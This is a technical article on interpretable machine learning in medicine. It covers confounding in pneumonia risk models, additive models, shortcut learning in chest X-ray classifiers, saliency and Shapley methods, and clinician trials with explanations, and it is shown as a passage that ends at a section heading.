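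The model was therefore right about asthmatic patients who received intensive care, but the hospitals wanted to know who could safely go home. Without hospital treatment, asthmatic patients have a much higher risk than average. A doctor who followed the model would have withheld the care that made their risk look low. This is *confounding by treatment*, in which a feature appears to lower risk because doctors give different treatment to patients who have it.

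The project's early papers don't include the asthma rule, so the story depends on the account of Caruana, who worked on the project. But he and his colleagues later confirmed the pattern by training new models on the same records.

### Why the team rejected its most accurate model

The most accurate models were neural networks, which combine their inputs through hundreds or thousands of weights that nobody can usefully interpret. The team also tried logistic regression, which gives each finding a weight and adds them up, and a program that learned if-then rules. One of the program's rules predicted survival for patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood. People found the asthma rule because they could read the rules the program had learned.

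The researchers reasoned that a neural network trained on the same data must also have learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct that by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive.

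In this early deployment decision, the team preferred one model because they could inspect and correct its reasoning, even though another had done better on held-out patients.

Choosing logistic regression over the neural network probably sacrificed less accuracy than the usual figures suggest. Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. Those figures match results that Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) published in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. Their models predicted deaths, severe complications and certain emergency admissions to intensive care, and more than half of these outcomes did not include a death. The regression scored 0.774 when trained on 1,601 patients but 0.828 when trained on 1,200 of them, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that the method of selecting variables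 may have caused the drop. A set of 35 readable rules reached 0.851, which was not significantly below the network's 0.863.

The network's score for predicting death in the 14,199 patients was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. The 1997 paper instead measured the death rate among patients predicted to survive, and its eight models were all within one percentage point of each other.

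### What a test on past records rewards

An invented example shows why ordinary testing would not have caught the fault. Some hospitals treat 10,000 patients with pneumonia. The 1,000 with asthma all go to intensive care, and 5% of them die. Of the other 9,000, 10% die. If the asthmatic patients stayed at home, 20% of them would die, but the records can't show this because none of them stayed at home.

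Developers train a model on 7,000 of the records, using asthma as the only input. It learns to give asthmatic patients a 5% risk and everyone else 10%. A doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous edits a copy to give asthmatic patients 20%. The developers test both versions on the remaining 3,000 records.

| | Patients | Actual deaths | Deaths predicted by original | Deaths predicted by edited copy |
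|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 300 | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| No asthma | 2,700 | 270 | 270 | 270 |

The original is perfectly calibrated, while the edited copy predicts four times too many deaths among asthmatic patients. The original has an AUC of 0.53, and the copy has an AUC of 0.47, which is worse than chance. On this evidence, the developers would discard the edited copy, even though it is the safer model.

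The model's fault harms patients only when its score changes how doctors treat them. External validation would not reveal the fault at any hospital that also sends asthmatic patients to intensive care. A silent trial would not reveal it either, because doctors who can't see the score keep treating these patients as before.

Suppose the hospitals run a trial of a policy of sending home anyone with a risk below 6%. One group of doctors sees the original model's score and another doesn't. Each group treats 4,000 patients, including 400 with asthma. Without the score, 20 of the asthmatic patients die. With it, 80 die if doctors always follow the policy, and 50 die if they overrule it half the time. Either increase would be hard to miss if researchers looked at asthmatic patients separately. They might have to do so to see the fault, because if doctors overrule the policy half the time, the totals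 for all patients would be 410 deaths with the score and 380 without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Cooper and colleagues proposed much the same design in 1997, with clinicians randomly assigned to have the model's predictions or not. They ruled out randomly assigning patients to home or hospital because it would have been unethical to send some severely ill people home. They also stated the assumption their models depended on, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues gave the same warning about the rule-learning program in their 1995 paper, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Anyone who knew that the records covered only hospital patients could see this problem without reading a model. The asthma rule identified a group of patients for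 whom the assumption was false.

The 2005 study included people treated at home. Its neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, of whom five (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Doctors had actually sent 280 home, of whom five (1.8%) had a bad outcome. The network looks slightly safer and would have avoided many admissions. But 132 of its 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and the comparison still assumes they would have done just as well at home. The paper describes its estimates as preliminary and recommends experimental studies. It also cites a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which clinicians who saw a mortality model's output used fewer hospital resources without harming patients. A trial of this kind was therefore feasible, although that one did not test the neural network.

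### A model that doctors can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of model, intended to be as accurate as the opaque ones and as easy to correct as the regression. A *generalised additive model* adds up a separate contribution from each input. Their version, called GA2M, also has terms for pairs of inputs. When it predicts death, it has the form

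log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the patient's probability of dying, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of death. The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. The function fⱼ turns the patient's value for one input, such as age, into a number of points, and fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case where there are no pairs and every fⱼ is a straight line, so each extra year of age adds the same amount. In a GA2M, each fⱼ can be a curve fitted to the data.

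The training method fits the single-input terms first. It then looks for pairs of inputs that help explain what those terms miss, and keeps the best ones. The 46 inputs form 1,035 possible pairs. The pneumonia model uses 10 of them, for a total of 56 terms.

A doctor reads each single-input term as a graph, with the input along the bottom and the points up the side. Points above zero raise the risk and points below zero lower it. On the age graph, the line is flat at about −0.25 up to age 50, then climbs to about 0.35 by 85. That 0.6 rise multiplies the odds of dying by about 1.8. Each two-input term is a heat map, with one input along each side and colour showing the points.

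To find a patient's risk, the doctor adds the patient's points to a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. If the points add up to +1, the total is −1.2 and the risk is 23%.

The asthma graph showed lower risk for patients with asthma, just as the old rule had. A doctor can correct the model by deleting this graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues centre every graph so that its average over the training patients is zero, which lets a doctor remove one without biasing the other predictions.

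Choosing the new value is harder. Deleting the term treats asthma as having no effect on risk, but the doctor believes it makes pneumonia more dangerous. She can't get a better number from the records because they don't show what happens to asthmatic patients at home, so she has to estimate it from other research or her own judgement. Other inputs may also lower the predicted risk for asthmatic patients. Wheezing, for example, has its own term, and many people who wheeze have asthma.

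Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of several models on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost both combine many decision trees and are opaque.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
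| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The GA2M matched or beat the opaque models on both tasks. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reported that the GA2M was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. These scores come from past records that contain the asthma pattern, so correcting it in the GA2M would probably lower its AUC slightly.

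### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

The pneumonia team could have kept its neural network and used a second program to explain it. Cynthia Rudin argues against this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She wants developers to build models that people can understand without such a program.

Like Babic and colleagues, Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs almost perfectly may use different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used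 race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, a program explaining the pneumonia network might have cited wheezing when the network was using asthma.

She also points out that people make more mistakes when using complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is just as accurate. She thinks such models remain rare partly because a company can't easily charge for rules that anyone can copy.

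She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure. She adds that reading a model can help people improve it. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while understanding the results and correcting the data brought much larger gains.

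An odd shape in the GA2M's heart-rate graph led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the pneumonia records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. The people who compiled the data had entered every rate in that range as zero, the same code they used for a missing value.

Recent work on clinical and other tabular data suggests that interpretable models often lose little accuracy, though the loss depends on the task. A 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues, cited in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026), found that machine learning performed no better than logistic regression for clinical prediction. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, an additive model from Microsoft Research, as comparable in accuracy to random forests and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines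 many decision trees. This comparison is a general claim rather than a result from patient data.

*An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) did find that XGBoost scored higher than an interpretable model at predicting falls, but the interpretable model still improved substantially on the tool already in use. That improvement may matter more to a hospital than the remaining gap, particularly as the paper notes that XGBoost takes specialist skills to deploy and maintain.

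Some researchers use an opaque model to produce a readable one. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) does this for heart transplantation. A nomogram is a chart on which a doctor looks up points for each finding and adds them up to estimate a patient's risk. Rudin's objection about faithfulness doesn't apply if the chart replaces the original model, because the doctor is then reading the model that makes the prediction. The chart needs its own validation, and the paper tests its charts on patients from a different period.

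Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too. She also concedes that some important decisions might require an opaque model, but says she has not encountered such a decision. Her argument is strongest for models like the pneumonia one, which use a few dozen measurements that doctors already understand.

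### Faults that look plausible

The asthma error was easy to spot because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They would not notice a confounded pattern that matched their beliefs.

Suppose, in another invented case, that a model of pneumonia deaths adds 0.2 points for heart failure. A doctor reading the graph would accept this, since heart failure ought to raise the risk. But perhaps it adds so little only because hospitals watch these patients closely, and at home it would add 0.8. The model would then multiply their odds of dying by 1.2, when the right figure for a discharge decision is 2.2. This error has the same cause as the asthma error, but the graph shows the increase in risk that the doctor expects.

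The actual GA2M contains patterns that are hard to judge. Its risk score jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, in a way that raises their risk of death, or that the jump may be an accident of the data. A doctor who expects very old patients to do badly has no reason to question it. Among cancer patients, the model gives the youngest the highest risks, which Caruana and colleagues attribute to cancers that began in childhood. Their explanation is reasonable, but they don't test it. They warn that their graphs show correlations, and that a graph can change when developers add or remove other inputs.

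Size is another obstacle. A doctor could look through 56 graphs in an afternoon, but the readmission model has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues examined it by picking three patients and listing the six terms that added most to each one's risk. This explains those patients' scores, but it would miss a dangerous term that mattered only for other patients.

In a talk two years later, Caruana (2017) described a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95 and said it was not safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. The asthma case supports his view that a high score is not enough, since a model can score well on past records and still have a dangerous fault. It is weaker evidence that an expert who reads the model will find its faults. The GA2M also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk of death, perhaps because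 these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. According to Caruana and colleagues, the original team did not recognise either problem, although it had both readable rules and a regression to inspect.

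## Chest X-ray models that learned shortcuts

Doctors could spot the asthma error because asthma was one of 46 named inputs. A model that reads chest X-rays has only pixels as inputs. The one that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* had nearly seven million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can find a mistake by reading through them. To find out what such a model relies on, people have to test it on new patients, apply post-hoc explanations, or both.

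Researchers have repeatedly found *shortcut learning* in chest X-ray models. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines this as reliance on a convenient cue that predicts the answer but is not the clinical sign the model was meant to detect. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. A model that detects drains will score well on these images, but in an emergency department it may miss patients who don't have a drain yet.

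### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional neural networks to recognise pneumonia, then measured AUC on held-out images from the same source as the training images and on images from elsewhere.

| Training images | AUC, same source | AUC, other hospitals |
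|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Three of the five external results were significantly worse than the internal ones. The other two were the single-source models' results in Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia, so the comparison could easily have missed a real drop in performance.

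The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the combined set because 34.2% of Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH images. As a result, about nine in ten of the pneumonia images in the combined set came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of signs of disease, gives an AUC of 0.861 on that set.

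A neural network could easily learn such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital system an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but other parts of the image also revealed the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

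This showed that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia model used it. To test that, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of the patients from each source had pneumonia, the model's AUC was 0.739 on the combined test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had it, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined images but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. This is the study's best evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut, and it came from changing the training data rather than from a heat map.

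### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that many of these groups took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering on the images, would then predict the diagnosis perfectly.

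They reproduced this arrangement in Dataset I, which combined 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from NIH. Dataset II seemed fairer because its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images came from the same region of Spain. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes a later version of the study, reports the results. A model trained on Dataset I had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images but 0.76 on Dataset II, losing about half its advantage over chance. A model trained on Dataset II had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out images and 0.70 on Dataset I.

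External validation revealed this drop in performance but did not explain it. One possible explanation that did not involve shortcuts was that images from publications show unusually clear disease, which would make the task different for each dataset. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by counting Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. It also remained with nine other network designs. Differences between the collections were therefore the most likely explanation, so the researchers inspected the models to find out which differences mattered.

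The team used heat maps, also called saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted side markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The team then edited the X-rays to check whether these features affected the diagnosis. Putting the side marker from a positive image onto a negative one raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture also raised the probability, and both findings held up in a random sample of images.

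The model was hard to repair even once the team knew about the markers. They cropped the images to remove most of the text and retrained the model, but it did no better on external data, probably because it could use other cues. Training on a third dataset, which took positive and negative images from the same hospitals over the same period, raised the AUC on Dataset I from 0.70 to 0.80, even though it had about a twentieth as many images as Dataset II.

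Inspection also gave a reason to doubt the external results, because some shortcuts work on more than one dataset. In both datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, and a network can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues did not prove that their models used sex, but if the models did, even the external result of 0.76 overstated how well the first model recognised the disease. The external test was reason enough to reject the models, but the inspection also showed the developers that they needed different data rather than a different network.

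### From gradients to a heat map

Grad-CAM is a popular way to make a saliency map, and several of the COVID-19 groups used it. It works in five steps:

1. The network processes the X-ray. Its last convolutional layer produces many *feature maps*, each a coarse grid showing how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. A 224 × 224 pixel image might give a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels.
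2. The program picks a diagnosis and calculates how much its score, y, would change if the value in each cell rose slightly. These rates of change are the *gradients*.
3. It averages the gradients over each feature map Aᵏ to give that map a weight, αₖ = average of ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ over all cells (i, j).
4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero: heatᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ).
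5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and overlays it in colour.

The interpretability gap comes from step 4, because adding the feature maps together hides which pattern the network detected.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In an explanation, the members are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between its output for this patient and its output when it has no information. The credit for input i is

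φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The last bracket is the change in output from adding i to S. The formula averages this change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose a pneumonia model has two inputs, a cloudy area in the lung and the use of a portable scanner. It predicts a 10% risk when given neither input, 30% when given only the cloudy area, 20% when given only the scanner, and 60% when given both.

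- The cloudy area adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its credit is 30 points.
- The scanner adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its credit is 20 points.

The credits add up to 50 percentage points, the full rise from 10% to 60%. An auditor would ask why scanner type contributed 20 of them. Portable scanners are often used for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so the model may be using scanner type as a sign of how ill someone is.

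Ten inputs form 1,024 sets, and an X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels, so programs such as SHAP only approximate these values. The programs also need a way to simulate removing an input, such as blurring part of an image or replacing it with grey, and the choice of method can change the values.

DeGrave and colleagues used a related method, *Expected Gradients*. It gradually turns a reference image into the patient's X-ray, adds up how much each pixel affects the output along the way, and averages the results over many references. They used COVID-negative X-rays as references, so each map showed which pixels made the output for the patient's X-ray differ from the output for typical negative X-rays.

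### Counterfactual images

A *counterfactual image* is an altered version of an X-ray that should lead to a different diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues trained one network to make negative X-rays look positive and another to do the reverse. They trained two more to distinguish the altered images from real ones, which pushed the first two to make convincing alterations. Converting an image and then back also had to restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. A person then compares the original and altered images to see what changed.

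In these pairs, the lungs became cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but side markers also appeared or vanished and the borders of the images changed. These networks learned how the two sets of images differed, not how the COVID-19 models worked, so the changes show which cues a model could use. The COVID-19 models usually gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis, so the alterations included most of the cues those models did use, but only the marker swap showed the effect of one particular cue.

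*RoentMod* (2025) describes a more targeted tool that adds a synthetic disease to a real X-ray while preserving the patient's other features. If adding one disease changes a model's score for another, the model is using the first as a cue for the second. *RoentMod* reports such shortcuts in models trained to detect several diseases and in a *foundation model*, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

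### Testing whether explanations are faithful

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which destroys what it had learned, and checks whether the maps change. The second compares maps from a network trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels. A method whose maps stay much the same despite these changes can't be explaining how the model connects images to diagnoses.

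Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharper pictures, failed. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without using any model. Some other methods gave intermediate results. The numbers behind their maps changed greatly, but a viewer could still make out the original object.

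Later work made these verdicts less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on a task where only one of several objects determines the answer. A method that passes may still produce inaccurate maps, because the test only measures whether the maps depend on the model.

Researchers have also tested whether heat maps locate disease. A common measure is the *hit rate*, which is how often the brightest point of a map falls inside the area that an expert outlined (*MedicalPatchNet*, 2025). In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested Grad-CAM on a benchmark of 520 findings in X-rays from Stanford. Its hit rate was 57.5% with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type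 of image model. Radiologists marking the same findings scored 88.8%. The convolutional network's hit rate ranged by disease from 96.4% for enlarged hearts in X-rays from NIH to 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in X-rays from Hanoi.

A low hit rate does not prove that a map is unfaithful, because the hit rate depends on both the model and the map. If a model detects collapsed lungs by the drains used to treat them, a faithful map should highlight the drain, which would count as a miss.

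### Whether a heat map reveals a wrong diagnosis

A doctor needs to know whether a particular diagnosis is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help show this when a model moves to a new hospital. They trained both types of network on NIH images, then examined 303,768 decisions by each at NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each decision was the model's answer about one possible finding in one X-ray.

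Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models reported were false positives. Performance also fell in ways that AUC did not show. At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked patients well for fluid in the lungs, with an AUC above 0.82, but its sensitivity at the threshold chosen at NIH fell from 42.4% to 0.8%.

Chapagai and colleagues scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest. If the chest filled 60% of an image but contained 90% of the highlighting, the score would be 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. They measured how well this score separated correct positive findings from false ones, again using an AUC where 0.5 is chance. At NIH, Grad-CAM had an AUC of 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer. The model's own confidence, measured as the distance between its output and its threshold, had AUCs of 0.646 and 0.660.

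Adding the map score to an error detector based on confidence never improved its AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector for the convolutional network worse. Maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so a rule learned at one hospital was wrong at the other. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced that share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the best maps reduced it only to 50.3%.

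Both networks' maps had passed the random-parameter test, so a map can depend on what a model learned and still not reveal the model's mistakes. This is partly because many convolutional networks compute their final score as an average over the cells of the last layer, and the map shows each cell's contribution to that average. The map therefore shows which parts of the image contributed to the score, but adds no independent evidence that the score is right.

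The chest score only roughly approximates a doctor's judgement, since a map centred on the wrong lung would score well. A radiologist might notice that error, and experiments have tested whether such maps improve clinicians' decisions. But the results give little reason to treat a plausible map as a sign that a diagnosis is correct.

### Reading internal features

Newer tools look for concepts inside a model instead of highlighting pixels. A foundation model represents each X-ray as a long list of numbers, and a single number may reflect several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that converts this list into a set of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept, such as fluid around the lung or a pacemaker.

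Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* that ten such features could recover up to 87.8% of a medical imaging model's performance on later tasks. A person could check a list of ten features, but a language model helped name them, so an auditor has to check that each name fits the images that activate the feature.

Concept methods have already found shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined a model that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the most important concepts was "wiring", which was active for images with pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. These devices show that a doctor already suspected illness. The ranking showed that wires mattered across the whole set of images, whereas a heat map might have highlighted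 one wire in one patient.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repaired a model by automatically picking out misleading concepts from a sparse autoencoder's features for chest X-rays, then penalising the model during training for relying on them. In a test with confounded data, this raised accuracy in the worst-performing group of images to the ceiling. The result is promising given that cropping failed, but researchers can only measure accuracy in the worst group if they already know which groups to compare.

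Finding a concept inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* makes this point about hospital identity and cites an experiment on a model for tissue slides. Zhang (2026) altered the model's features so that the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The diagnosis therefore didn't require most of the information about the hospital. But removing such information can do harm, because some hospitals treat sicker patients and that difference may be medically relevant.

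### What auditors can find

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their evidence supports requiring developers and auditors to inspect models this way, since they can follow up a suspicious heat map by editing X-rays or changing the training data. It doesn't support giving each doctor a heat map, because doctors can't do either of these things.

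Even experts can miss a shortcut if they look at too few images. DeGrave points out that several COVID-19 groups had published saliency maps for only one to three X-rays and reported no problem. If a shortcut were visible in one map in ten, there would be a 73% chance that none of three randomly chosen maps showed it, while at least one of 100 maps almost certainly would. DeGrave therefore recommends examining whole populations of images, but warns that this takes a lot of work and may require medical knowledge.

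*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) similarly accepts that explanation tools are useful for debugging, but argues that users' confidence should rest on experts' verification of a system's outputs rather than on post-hoc explanations. Under this approach, doctors would rely on experts to check the system.

The main objection is that auditors, too, may find only the faults they think to look for. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check a set of X-rays for one named cue. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, but no such shortcuts in three other collections. Those three could still contain shortcuts that the networks weren't trained to detect.

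Some cues are easy to overlook. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays with 100% accuracy. They realised only after looking through the images that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had inverted colours. Other cues may be invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images, although human experts could see no sign of it.

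Counterfactual images and sparse autoencoders reduce this problem because nobody has to name the cue in advance, but someone still has to recognise it when it appears. External validation can expose a shortcut that nobody has recognised, because a difference in scanners or markers can lower a model's performance at a new hospital. But a model that relies on chest drains may pass an external test, as may the one that rated asthma as protective, because hospitals everywhere treat these patients in the same way. An auditor who saw drains highlighted in many maps would recognise the mistake, but a cue that was both invisible and common to every hospital could escape both the auditor and the external test.

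## Experiments in which clinicians saw explanations

Chapagai and colleagues judged heat maps with a computed score. Other researchers have shown clinicians similar cases with and without explanations and compared their diagnoses. A good explanation would help clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, and so reduce *overreliance*, which means following AI advice when it is wrong.

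Higher accuracy does not prove that an explanation has done this. Suppose a doctor working alone would diagnose 700 of 1,000 patients correctly, and an AI would diagnose 800 correctly, with mistakes unrelated to hers. The AI would then be right about 240 of the patients she gets wrong and wrong about 140 of those she gets right. Its effect on her accuracy depends on how often she switches to its answer in each group.

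| How often she switches to the AI's answer | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time, whether it is right or wrong | 120 | 70 | +5.0 points |
| Three-quarters of the time, whether it is right or wrong | 180 | 105 | +7.5 points |
| Half the time when it is right, a tenth when it is wrong | 120 | 14 | +10.6 points |

An explanation that moved her from the first row to the second would raise her accuracy without making her better at telling right advice from wrong. If the AI were right about only 600 patients, the same explanation would do harm, because she would lose 7.5 points instead of 5. Supporters of explanations hope for something like the third row, where she recognises most of the bad advice. An experiment can distinguish these cases only if it reports results for right and wrong advice separately.

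### A model that researchers biased on purpose

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested heat maps on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and published the results in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply the blood with enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide from it. For each patient, they saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting disease of the airways.

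Participants first diagnosed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline. For six more patients, they saw AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map with each prediction.

The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. Each participant saw one of them. The first always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The second always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. In each case, predictions for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model.

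The researchers produced the pneumonia bias by training a network to predict age and presenting its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The resulting heat maps, shown in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, while the standard model's maps highlighted relevant areas of the lung. The co-author Michael Sjoding explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the heart failure maps highlighted body fat. These conditions were favourable for explanations, because clinicians only had to notice that the maps showed the model relying on something irrelevant.

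Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, with 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data) in brackets.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may have prevented more than half of the harm or added slightly to it. Clinicians who saw them were still clearly less accurate than they had been without any AI. With the standard model, heat maps added 1.5 points, but this could also be chance, since the two intervals overlap a great deal.

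If the averages are taken at face value, the AI without heat maps would do more harm than good once the bias affected more than about 20% of patients, or 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3). With heat maps, the threshold rises to about 33%, or 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1). An explanation could therefore make a flawed system somewhat safer overall even if most clinicians missed the flaw. But in a real hospital the whole loss would fall on one group, such as patients over 80.

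Accuracy figures cannot show whether the clinicians ignored the heat maps or misread them. According to the University of Michigan, Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand what an explanation is communicating. A bright patch on the spine means little to a doctor who doesn't know that it shows what the model relied on. Even if she knows that, she still has to work out that bone density is a sign of age and that age alone is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. She may also have good reasons of her own to suspect pneumonia, so she might agree with the prediction and ignore the map.

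### Heat maps in other studies

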